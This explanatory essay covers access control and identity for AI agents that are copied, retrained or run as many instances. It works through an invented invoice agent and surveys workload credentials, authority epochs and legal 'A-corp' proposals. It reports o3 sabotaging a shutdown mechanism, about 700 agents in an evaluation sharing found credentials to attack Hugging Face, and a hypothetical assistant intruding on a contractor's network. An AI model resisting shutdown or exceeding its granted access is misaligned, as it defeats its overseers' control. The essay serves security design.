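# Access control for AI systems that are copied, retrained or run as many instances

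## Access control and why it assumes a stable subject

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which data or equipment. A subject is anything that requests access, such as a person, a program or an AI agent. A resource is what the subject requests access to, such as a file, a database or a bank account. An operation is an action on a resource, such as reading a file, editing a database or making a payment from an account. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource. A grant is the act or record that gives a subject its permissions, together with any limits and an expiry date.

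Access control grew out of shared computers. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, wrote that the original motive was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users, whether by destroying their data, reading it without permission or taking more than a fair share of the machine. He added that all these reasons apply equally to programs.

Access control mostly assumes that the subject of a grant stays the same from one request to the next, but an AI agent may not. An agent is a model with its instructions, memory and tools, set up to act for someone. Its operators can copy it, the company that built the model can retrain it, and a server can stop and restart it many times a day. Designers can attach an agent's permissions to a role (a named job, whoever holds it), an identity or a single task. An important question is how well each option works when the subject changes.

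### The access matrix

Lampson described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject (his word was "domain"), each column to a resource, and each cell holds the operations that this subject may perform on that resource. Part of the matrix for an accounts office might look like this:

| Subject | Vendor register | Purchase orders | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clerk | read | read, create | |
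| Finance manager | read, edit | read | submit, cancel |
| Invoice agent | read, edit | read, close | prepare, submit, cancel |

The purchasing clerk's empty cell means that the clerk has no access to payments.

The cells can change, and the matrix also records who may change them. In Lampson's version, a subject with "owner" access to a resource can add any permission on that resource to anyone's row. A subject with "control" over another subject can remove permissions from that other subject's row. Otherwise, a subject can pass on a permission it holds only if the permission carries a mark he called the copy flag, and that subject decides whether the new holder gets the flag too. Without the flag, he wrote, nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away.

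These rules make it hard to tell whether a certain person could ever open a certain file. An administrator has to check the cell, then whether that person could change the cell, then whether they could change who may change it, and so on.

Most cells in a large organisation's matrix are empty, so real systems rarely store the whole table. *Access Control* (Sandhu and Samarati, 1994) describes the two usual ways of dividing it. An access control list stores a column, which is kept with the resource and records every subject that may use it. The list for the payment system above would hold the finance manager (submit, cancel) and the invoice agent (prepare, submit, cancel). A capability list stores a row, which is kept with the subject and records every resource the subject may use. Each entry can be a capability token, which is unforgeable and both names a resource and permits its use.

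Access control lists and capability lists hold the same facts, but each makes different information easy to find. With access control lists, an administrator can see at once who has access to the payment system, and can shut everybody out by emptying one list. Finding everything that the invoice agent can reach means checking the list of every resource in the company. Revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before it expires, is also slow when it covers all of a subject's access, because somebody has to go through every list. Sandhu and Samarati observe that administrators often delete the subject's account instead, which works when a person leaves but is clumsy if they only change jobs. With capability lists, an administrator can see at once everything a subject can do, but has to search every subject's list to find out who can use the payment system.

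The choice between lists and tickets also affects accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explains access control using a guard at a door. A guard with a list checks a label on the running program, which identifies the user accountable for it. A guard who takes tickets checks only that the ticket is genuine, regardless of who presents it or how they got it. The ticket system therefore links access less closely to an accountable person, and the link weakens further when an agent hands work to other agents.

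### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that subject may do. Sandhu and Samarati distinguish strictly between authentication and access control, which begins after authentication has succeeded and makes decisions that are only as reliable as the identification. A subject authenticates by presenting a credential, which is data that proves its identity or permissions, such as a password or a signed token.

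Lampson illustrated the division of labour with an idealised computer on which processes (running programs) communicate only by messages. The system adds the sender's number to the start of each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. The receiver can grant access just by checking that number. The number need not be secret, and in Lampson's example one user shouts it across the room to another.

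All this depends on a condition that Lampson stated in passing, that a given number "always refers to the same process". The operating system can ensure that the number stays with the same process, but the stamp doesn't show whether the program still does what it did last week.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described a mechanism for checking access called a reference monitor. It sits between subjects and resources and compares attempted accesses with a list of authorised ones. It must be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed all three requirements. It suspended the hardware's memory checks while its own privileged code ran, and teams of authorised attackers had already broken into it.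 With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

Anderson also stated explicitly that a reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, which some other mechanism has to supply. If that mechanism misidentifies a user, even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce the wrong row of the access matrix.

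Saltzer and Schroeder added eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, least privilege, says that a subject should get only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident and the number of programs that have to be examined after a misuse.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every resource, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This gives designers a reason to be wary of the common shortcut of saving an earlier approval and skipping the next check. If they do save approvals, they have to update them whenever the underlying authority changes.

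A system with fail-safe defaults allows only the access that someone has explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed for years.

The other five principles call for simple mechanisms, designs that do not depend on secrecy, two separate keys where feasible, little machinery shared between users, and interfaces that people will use correctly without thinking.

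These are good rules, but they do not cover a change in the subject. Complete mediation calls for an update when the authority changes, not when the subject changes and the authority stays the same. The invoice agent had permission to submit payments yesterday and still has it today, even if a different model now runs under that name. Fail-safe defaults do not help either, because they guard against access that nobody approved, and somebody approved the invoice agent's access.

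### What an agent consists of

The gap is hard to notice with a human employee, because the person who passed the interview is the same person who logs in, and there is only one of them. An AI agent's name, however, refers to several things that can change separately.

The lowest layer is the model version, one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Retraining produces another version. The next layer is the configuration, the instructions, tools and settings that turn a general model into a specific agent, such as an invoice agent. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own context (the text it is currently working from) and its own start and end times. The owner is the person or organisation answerable for the agent. This use of "owner" is unrelated to the "owner" access in Lampson's cells.

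One model version can serve many configurations in different companies. One configuration can run as a single instance or as several hundred, and its owner can change the model while keeping the configuration. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and be granted different permissions. So "the model has permission to pay invoices" is imprecise, and "the agent has permission" is also imprecise without more detail.

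In conventional software, as Zhou and Zhang put it, programmers fix the sequence of calls in code. An agent instead works out its sequence as it goes, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. Two routes to the same goal may need different permissions, and a single action may set off effects in other tools, agents and outside services. Least privilege is therefore harder to apply, because nobody knows the full list of needed permissions when the task begins. Whoever approves an agent is also approving its way of making choices, which can change even if its list of tools stays the same.

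### Copying, retraining and restarting

Copying means starting another instance from the same model version and configuration while the earlier ones keep running. It breaks the assumption that a grant has one holder. Older systems allowed for a version of this. Saltzer and Schroeder made the unit of accountability a "principal", usually a user, and let many running programs carry the same principal's label. Sandhu and Samarati let a subject create further subjects, which it could usually suspend or terminate. Both arrangements track whose programs these are but don't set how many there can be. The access matrix has a row for the invoice agent but no place to record how many invoice agents are running. This does no harm while the agents only read purchase orders, but it matters a good deal once they spend money.

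Retraining changes a model's weights and so produces a new version. For access control, this has the same effect as a supplier swapping in a different model: administrators can no longer assume that the account holder behaves as it did when somebody approved its access. A grant records a judgement made at one time, about a subject that somebody had tested or at least watched at work. People change too, but usually slowly, and the changes that matter most to an employer, such as a new job or a resignation, go through a personnel office that can tell the administrators. When a new model version runs under an old account name, administrators get no such notice unless somebody arranges it.

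Ordinary software updates raise a milder form of the same problem. Engineers can compare old and new code line by line and, for a small change, often predict what will differ. They learn much less about what an agent will do by comparing two sets of weights, so they have to run the new version to see how it behaves.

Restarting replaces one instance with another, which may run the same model version but begins with an empty context or with whatever notes the old one saved. This breaks the assumption that the holder of a permission persists. A session key, a half-finished operation or a condition that a manager typed into the conversation may belong to an instance that no longer exists. Zhou and Zhang describe two related hazards: a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, and a message can sit in a queue after its approval has lapsed. If an instance submits a payment and crashes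 before the confirmation arrives, its replacement has the same permission to pay and may pay again because the invoice looks unpaid.

In practice these events often happen together. A routine upgrade installs a new model version, stops every running instance and starts new ones, perhaps more than before.

### The invoice agent

Take an invented but ordinary case. The accounts department of a manufacturer sets up an agent to handle incoming invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, checks that the prices agree and that the goods have arrived, and submits the payment. If something does not match, it writes to the vendor. The finance manager is the agent's owner, and in month one she approves a single grant with 12 permissions:

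| Resource | Permitted operations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice inbox | read, mark as processed | 2 |
| Purchase orders | read, close | 2 |
| Delivery records | read | 1 |
| Vendor register | read, edit | 2 |
| Payment system | prepare, submit, cancel | 3 |
| Email to vendors | send | 1 |
| Agent platform | start a sub-agent | 1 |

Some of these are more dangerous than they look. Anyone who can edit the vendor register, for example, can change the bank account that receives a vendor's payments.

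The grant caps payments at €20,000 a day. It names "the invoice agent" as the holder but does not specify whether the cap applies to all running copies together or to each one separately. The department runs the agent as 40 instances, each with its own share of the queue, and the platform restarts any instance that crashes. An instance can also start sub-agents and pass them part of its work, such as tracking down a missing delivery note.

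In month three, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The agent keeps its name, configuration, 12 permissions and cap.

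## What a permission can be attached to

Whether the invoice agent should keep its 12 permissions in month three depends on what the finance manager gave them to. She granted them to "the invoice agent", which could mean the model's weights, the instructions and tools around them, any of the 40 running copies, the notes and history that pass from one copy to the next, or the manager herself, who is responsible for all of it. She had no reason to choose between these in month one, but the new model changes only some of them.

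*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts machine identities into four types, because people who confuse them tend to adopt solutions that do not fit the problem. Three of the types, model, agent and workload identity, correspond respectively to the model version, the configuration and the instance.

The fourth type, delegated identity, is what a person or organisation has authorised software to do on their behalf. This grant can be traced back to an owner, and a model, a configuration or an instance can each hold one. Otsuka and colleagues do not have a separate type for an agent's memory, but it belongs in the comparison because some designers treat memory as what makes an agent the same agent over time.

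| Grant attached to | Copying | Retraining | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Survives: the permission, in every copy that anyone runs. Lost: any link to one company or job. | Survives: the old version's permission. Lost: permission for the new version. | Survives: the permission. Lost: the context. |
| Configuration | Survives: the permission, in every instance. Lost: a fixed number of holders. | Survives: the permission. Lost: the assurance that earlier tests gave. | Survives: the permission. Lost: the context. |
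| Running instance | Survives: the original's permission. Lost: nothing, but the copy gets no permission. | Survives: the permission, until the old instance stops. Lost: permission for its replacement. | Survives: nothing. Lost: the permission and the context. |
| Persistent record | Survives: the name and history, in both copies. Lost: certainty about which copy has authority. | Survives: the name, history and permission. Lost: the match between the history and the model. | Survives: whatever the agent saved. Lost: the rest of the context. |
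| Owner | Survives: a person who answers for every copy. Lost: knowledge of which copy acted. | Survives: the same person. Lost: knowledge of how the agent behaves. | Survives: the same person. Lost: the context. |

### Weights, configurations and instances

Retraining ends a grant to a model version, which is useful because somebody has to decide again before the new version can pay anyone. But weights are far too broad a target. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently in context. The manufacturer's supplier may sell the same model to a bank, a games studio and several of the manufacturer's own vendors. Read literally, a grant to the weights would let a vendor's sales agent submit payments from the manufacturer's account.

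Nobody would write such a grant on purpose, but people make a similar mistake when they say that a model "has passed our tests" and so can handle payments. The tests covered that model with one set of instructions and tools, so they are only weak evidence of how it will behave with a different set.

It is also hard to confirm which weights are running. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card is only a disclosure and gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. A company that wants that guarantee has to check a fingerprint of the weights.

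The configuration is probably closest to what the finance manager had in mind. It describes the job, it belongs to her company, and all 40 instances share it. But a grant to the configuration passes to the new model in month three without anyone looking at it. Otsuka and colleagues also locate most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration. An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice, steal the agent's credentials or misuse its tools without changing the model. An unchanged configuration file therefore doesn't show that the agent is still doing what its owner intended.

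Many companies do not yet attach permissions to a configuration. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as subjects in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that programs send to identify themselves. If the invoice agent shares a key with the payroll software, the payment system cannot tell them apart, so choosing between weights, configurations and instances has no practical effect.

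A permission granted to a single instance is the narrowest kind. Copying the instance doesn't create a second holder, and the permission ends when the instance does. Systems that issue credentials to running processes make this practical. But Otsuka and colleagues observe that such a credential proves which process is calling and doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

With 40 instances that crash and restart, though, no manager can approve each one by hand. Software has to issue the permissions, following a rule such as "every instance of the invoice configuration may read purchase orders". The finance manager therefore decides on the rule, which applies to a configuration or a role. Instance-level grants limit how long each permission lasts and make it easier to see which instance used it, but the manager still has to decide which configurations or roles should have it.

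### Why copied memory does not carry authority

Someone who has used an assistant for two years may regard it as the same assistant after it moves from a laptop to a server, gets a new model and switches to a different chat service. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, take this intuition seriously and define a lasting agent by three components:

P = (I, M, B)

I is the agent's identity record, which includes its name, relationships and values. M is its private memory and unfinished work. B is the agent's body, meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the software that runs it and the host machine are replaceable. When the agent only moves from one model or machine to another, I and B must stay at the same version. M may grow, but it must continue from the old memory.

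By this definition, the invoice agent is still the same agent through month three. But the definition is administrative, and Zhao and Zhao accept that different models running the same record may differ in wording, competence or style. A permission attached to the record would therefore survive a change of model, which is the change most likely to affect how the agent uses that permission. Attaching permissions to the record may be fine for reading a calendar, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent move money.

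A second difficulty arises when a technician copies the agent's folder to another server, because both folders then contain the same name, history and half-finished payment. Zhao and Zhao conclude that a stable name is not enough, because two copies can share a lineage without both being entitled to continue as the original. They therefore keep the authority to act separate from the memory, and require somebody to coordinate which copy has that authority.

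The method relies on a number called an authority epoch. To move an agent, the operator first stops the old copy from taking new work and advances the number, so that any system that follows the scheme refuses requests made under the old number. The operator then saves the agent's state and checks that the new machine can run it. The new machine connects with its own credentials, loads the memory, and starts work only after a final check and under a new epoch. The saved state can refer to passwords and keys without containing them, so they need not be copied with the memory.

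Suppose instance 7 of the invoice agent has a note recording that the manager approved a €9,000 payment, and a copy of instance 7 has the same note. The note is evidence that she approved the payment once, but the copy should still have to obtain its own authority before it submits anything.

This protection depends on Zhao and Zhao's assumptions that the copies respect the authority records and that outside effects pass through software that enforces them. They acknowledge that services such as Slack and Telegram do not check their epoch numbers. If the technician's copy includes a working password for the payment system, it can pay invoices even if the authority record doesn't permit it. Stopping it would require a change in the payment system, such as revoking the password. Designers therefore have to enforce the rule that "copied memory carries no authority", first of all by keeping credentials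 out of the memory.

Zhao and Zhao tested the design on their own software, Enoch. One established agent kept its identity, memory and task history through a change of machine, a switch from Codex to Claude and a move to a different chat service. In a separate supervised study, they switched an agent from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. After a qualification run, all five round trips worked at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs with no switch. When they deliberately interrupted a worker, the software rejected an out-of-date reply and recorded the task as complete only once. These small trials of cooperative copies support the claim that the records can survive a move. The trials did not include a copy that tried to keep its authority, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that an agent behaves the same after a switch.

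### Thin and thick identity

Attaching permissions to the owner avoids these problems, because copying, retraining and restarting leave the owner unchanged. But knowing the owner isn't enough to find out which of 40 instances paid an invoice twice. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats these as separate problems. "Thin" identity connects each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity specifies which AI acted, where "an AI" means a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals, however many models or instances it includes.

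Their example is set in 2030. A household asks its AI assistant to speed up the wifi. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and uses cheap open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later, FBI agents tell the household it has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Thin identity would show which person or company that agent was working for, and thick identity would settle whether the assistant and its 17 copies were one actor or 18.

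Thin identity resembles the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers for AI systems. Arbel and colleagues class this among the approaches that could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. Even the thin problem is harder than it looks, because people who use agents risk liability for what those agents do and so would mostly prefer the actions to be hard to trace.

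Thick identity matters for access control when an administrator has to withdraw permissions. If instance 12 of the invoice agent sends money to a fraudster, the administrator could suspend that instance alone. This works if instance 12 read a malicious invoice that no other instance saw. If the fault lies in instructions that all 40 instances share, the other 39 would keep running with the same fault. Suspending all 40 would be safe in both cases, but if only instance 12 was affected, it would stop the accounts department for little benefit.

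Arbel and colleagues make a similar point with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either one succeeds, the law has to punish both, or Anna will confess to everything. The right unit for penalties therefore depends on how the twins' goals relate, and Arbel and colleagues think the same is true of AI agents.

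That unit is hard to identify in practice. Agents built on different companies' models can work together on one task, while two copies of one model with different prompts can pursue different goals. Developers can replace an agent's parts one at a time until none of the original parts remain. Researchers cannot yet read an agent's goals from its weights, and its behaviour can mislead them.

Some legal scholars doubt that the law needs thick identity. Jack Balkin, quoted by Arbel and colleagues, wrote that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could hold only the employer liable, since the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped it. They expect the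 same problem with owners of AI agents, because people use agents to avoid checking every decision.

The disagreement is about whether agents have goals stable enough for penalties to influence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interested concern to their copies. That may be right, but if a sentence in a prompt can change the behaviour, the boundaries of the "agent" may be too unstable for a permission to be attached to it.

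### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a new legal entity rather than trying to find the boundaries by inspection. Humans would own this algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and any change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

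An A-corp would act through a secure digital certificate that identifies it, and nothing done without the certificate would legally count as its action. An AI that holds the master key could spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and issue limited tokens to other AIs. One token might let an instance inspect network settings but not change them, while another might let a different instance make purchases of up to $100. A public registry would hold the matching public keys, so that a bank could check a signature and its limits in well under a second. The bank would not need to know which model was running, or whether it was the same instance as yesterday.

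If the manufacturer set up its invoice agent this way, the A-corp would hold the permissions and the instances would carry only tokens. The A-corp would remain the same single company when an instance was copied or the model was retrained. An investigator could trace a signed payment from its token to the master key and then to the human owner.

This solves the problem of thin identity fairly directly, using existing kinds of registries and digital signatures. But anything an AI does under the A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's own act. If the company gives broad permissions to the wrong AI, it cannot legally disown the result, even by arguing that the AI exceeded its instructions.

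Arbel and colleagues rely on that harshness to produce thick identity. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. The AI with the master key would therefore have good reason to share broad permissions only with AIs that have the same goals, and to give the rest narrow ones. Some AIs with master keys would misjudge which AIs share their goals, and their A-corps would lose their assets and fail. The surviving A-corps would tend to be those whose AIs work toward the same goals.

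The argument about thick identity is much more speculative than the one about thin identity. It assumes that AIs respond to the loss of company assets roughly as managers do, and that they can judge one another's goals or at least hedge against misjudging them. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal incentives, but nobody has run an A-corp. Selection is also a slow safeguard, because badly run A-corps may hurt people before they fail. The new model in month three is a problem here too, because the A-corp keeps its legal identity even if its goals have changed with the weights, and outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong.

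Arbel and colleagues answer several objections:

- **AIs have no fear or pain for a penalty to work on.** They reply that an agent only has to behave in ways that promote its goals, and that losing resources makes those goals harder to reach.
- **A deceptive AI could behave well until it had gathered enough resources to turn on people.** They reply that the law could see and confiscate an A-corp's resources, and that other A-corps would have reasons to defend the legal order. They accept that this would not solve the whole problem.
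- **A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy.** They reply that governments could tax them and that voters could restrict them. This assumes that people would keep enough political power to do so, which is part of what worries the critics.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime.

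On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, the same three authors report in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The authors think his objection has force against the bill as written. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but it does not require a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to find the right company to sue. The authors argue that their own version would fill that gap.

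The problem of criminals switching identities deserves more attention than it gets. Arbel and colleagues list it among the objections they plan to answer, but the three replies they give, described above, don't address it directly. The closest they come is a footnote saying that registering and funding each new A-corp would cost money. How much it should cost matters, and economists have studied a version of this question for reputations.

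### Permissions earned by a track record

Employers often give people more authority as they prove themselves. The finance manager might likewise raise the invoice agent's daily cap from €20,000 to €50,000 after three months without a mistake. A good record is some evidence of competence. It can also discourage misconduct, but only if the holder would lose something by ruining it. For example, a seller who can abandon an account with a bad reputation and open a new one the same day has little to lose.

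Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice mathematically. An agent has a reputation score, F, and a measure of how much evidence supports it, M. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine v(F, M), the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of what it is handling and start again from a worse position. Leaving aside the cost of good work and of tying up a deposit, the immediate advantage of stealing is:

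(θ − f − d) × v(F, M) − c

Here θ is the share of the business that the agent could steal, f is its fee, d is any deposit it would forfeit (all three per unit of business), and c is the fixed cost of starting again. The agent weighs this against the future income it would lose by damaging its reputation.

A hypothetical bookkeeping agent handles €100,000 of clients' money a month and charges 2%. It could steal 60% of the money, would then spend €5,000 on a fresh start, and has put down no deposit. Stealing would bring in €53,000 more than a month of honest work. If good reviews doubled its business, its honest fees would rise from €2,000 to €4,000 a month, but the immediate advantage of stealing would rise to €111,000.

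A trusted agent has more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues prove that the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when the amount available to steal grows faster than the future income that honesty would protect. They add that a growing temptation does not by itself make cheating worthwhile. Even so, a manager who rewards a good record with a higher spending cap also increases what the agent could gain by abusing it.

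A deposit can offset this. In the example, the larger agent would have to forfeit more than €111,000 to cancel the immediate advantage of stealing. Deposits also cost honest agents, who can't use the money for anything else.

Gatta and colleagues also compare letting an agent carry on under its damaged name after misconduct with forcing it to start again under a new one. They find that, for a well-established agent, a forced restart is the stronger deterrent if the future value of any given reputation is the same in both cases, because the agent loses its long history as well as its good score. This is compatible with the worry about disposable names, because starting again is hardly a punishment if a newcomer can win trust in a week rather than years.

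The model assumes a decision-maker that cares about its lifetime income. This assumption fits the person or company behind an agent better than the agent itself. An invoice-processing instance that will shut down on Friday has no income next year to protect, and a copy can inherit a good reputation it did not earn. It makes more sense to take the deposit from the owner, who will still be there next year.

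A public registry for AI agents shows how reputation works in practice when names are cheap. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected its registration and feedback records on three blockchains from the launch in late January and early February 2026 until 13 May:

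| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

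Most registered names did not lead to a working agent. Even the small percentages in the second row may be too high, because Xiong and colleagues call the service addresses "live" in one place and only "declared" in another. Almost half of all registrations on Ethereum were made in bulk transactions.

The ratings were less reliable. The registry prevents an agent's controllers from rating it, but one person can pose as many unrelated reviewers (a Sybil attack). Reviewers rarely gave evidence of a real transaction. They also used different scales, and a single extreme rating could shift an agent's total. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and feedback is linked to the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire somebody else's good reputation with the identity.

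These results come from a young market that anyone could join, and the Sybil figures are based on suspicious patterns, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. The results are strong reasons not to base permissions on open ratings of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence against using a company's own records. The manufacturer controls who can create an account, and its payment logs would be much harder to fake than a five-cent review.

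The good record may belong to a model version or configuration that is no longer running. In month three, the old model's payments appear under the same name as the new model's. If the finance manager wants to raise the cap because of that record, she needs to know which model version and configuration made the payments. She can then raise the cap only for that combination, and keep the new model on the old cap until it has its own record.

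## How a running instance proves which one it is

The finance manager can keep separate records for the old and new models only if the payment system can tell which software made each payment. The system has little evidence of this besides the credential that an instance presents when it connects.

The simplest credential is a shared API key. A technician puts one key into the configuration, and all 40 instances load it when they start. The payment system can check that a caller has the key, but it can't distinguish between instance 7, instance 12, the technician's laptop and a thief. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that API keys do not prove identity and give broad access to whatever the service offers. People also tend to leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If instance 12 leaks the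 key, the technician has to cut off all 40 instances and give each a new key.

Shared keys are probably common, but the most quoted figures come from companies with something to sell. Otsuka and colleagues repeat two percentages that seem to come from one survey, 21.9% for organisations that treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% for shared keys. Claw Times, relaying a VentureBeat article, credits the survey to Gravitee, which sells API management software. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, credits a report by AGAT Software, which sells security software. Gravitee is the more likely source, because VentureBeat attributes the survey itself to Gravitee, while AGAT's report may have quoted another company's survey.

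The two percentages also measure different things. According to The Nexus Guard, the survey covered more than 900 executives and practitioners, and the 45.6% figure refers to technical teams that use shared keys for authentication between agents. This is a narrower measure than the share of all organisations that run agents on shared keys.

Other surveys also indicate that shared credentials are widespread, though none supports a figure as exact as 45.6%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that agents most commonly authenticated with static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts, and that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. A survey it produced with Aembit, which sells identity management for software, found that most agents do not operate as distinct identities.

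### SPIFFE and SPIRE, step by step

Workload identity replaces the shared key with short-lived credentials that software issues to running programs, called workloads. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for workloads' names and credentials, and SPIRE (the SPIFFE Runtime Environment) is software that issues them. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small helper program on each machine. Its developers call the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

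For the invoice agent, the process would go as follows:

1. **Registration.** An administrator lists the properties that a program must have to receive a certain name. The entry might give the name "invoice-agent" to any program that runs under the company's invoice service account and comes from a container image with a particular fingerprint. A container image is a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run.
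2. **Attestation of the machine.** When a machine joins the system, its helper has to prove to the server which machine it is running on. On a rented cloud machine, it can present a document that the cloud provider has signed. The server then gives the helper a credential of its own.
3. **Attestation of the process.** Instance 7 starts and requests an identity from the helper on its machine, without sending a password. The helper looks up the instance's properties in the operating system and the container platform, and compares them with the registration. A rogue program on the same machine can make the same request, but its properties will not match.
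4. **Issue.** The instance receives a private key, which makes signatures, and a certificate, which links the matching public key to the name "invoice-agent". The certificate carries the server's signature and an expiry time.
5. **Mutual authentication.** Instance 7 connects to the payment system. Each side sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the protocol that secures websites, and it requires no secret that both sides know in advance.
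6. **Renewal.** The helper obtains a new certificate before the old one expires. If an instance crashes, its replacement goes through step 3 and gets its own credential.

This in effect extends Lampson's sender numbers to many machines, because the helper and the server confirm a name that the instance did not choose.

The name may not distinguish instance 7 from instance 12. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of instances of one configuration without anyone enrolling each one, but this depends on how the instances are registered. If all 40 instances run from the same image under the same service account, they match one entry and are all named "invoice-agent". The payment system can then tell them from the payroll software, which is an improvement on a shared key, but it can't tell which of them paid an invoice twice. To distinguish them, the platform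 has to give each instance some property of its own and register names by rule, such as "invoice-agent/7".

Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already runs SPIFFE in production together with related standards. Many older services still accept only an API key, which a company can keep in a vault, a separate program that stores and protects secrets. HashiCorp's Vault accepts SPIFFE credentials directly, so an instance can identify itself and retrieve a secret without another password. In some designs the vault calls the outside service itself, so the instance never holds the key.

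### Bearer credentials and proof of possession

API keys and many of the access tokens that programs use are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. A token that expires in an hour limits the damage from a theft, but during that hour it does not distinguish the thief from the rightful holder.

A proof-of-possession token works only with a private key. The instance signs each request with that key, and the receiver checks the signature against the public key specified in the token. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the signature covers the type of request, its destination address, the time and a random number unique to that request. Someone who finds the token in a log can't sign a new request without the private key. Resending an old request should also fail, because the receiver can check its time and random number.

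Mutual TLS proves possession of a key too, but only to the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose instance 7 sends its payment request through a gateway, which opens a second connection to the payment system. The payment system receives the gateway's certificate but no proof of who made the original request. A signature that travels with the request solves this. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing such signatures for running programs, and DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) provides similar proof for the tokens that people and programs use to reach online services.

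A recent attack shows how easily agents can share access. In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents set up an unauthorised channel, found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and shared access information. About 700 of them joined an attack on the site. Proof-of-possession credentials would probably have been harder to share, unless the agents could also read and send the private keys. The agents also exploited software vulnerabilities, which better credentials would not have fixed.

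### What happens when somebody clones an instance

Proof of possession protects against someone who copies the token. It does much less against someone who copies the whole instance.

Suppose instance 7 runs on server A with a certificate that expires at 11:00. At 10:20 a technician copies its memory and disk to server B and starts the copy. If the instance was using an API key, the copy can also use it until somebody replaces the key. If it was using a bearer token that expires at 11:00, the copy can use the token until then.

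The result may be the same with a proof-of-possession credential. The private key was in the instance's memory, so the clone has it too and can sign new requests with the correct time and new random numbers. Nothing in those requests would cause the payment system to reject them.

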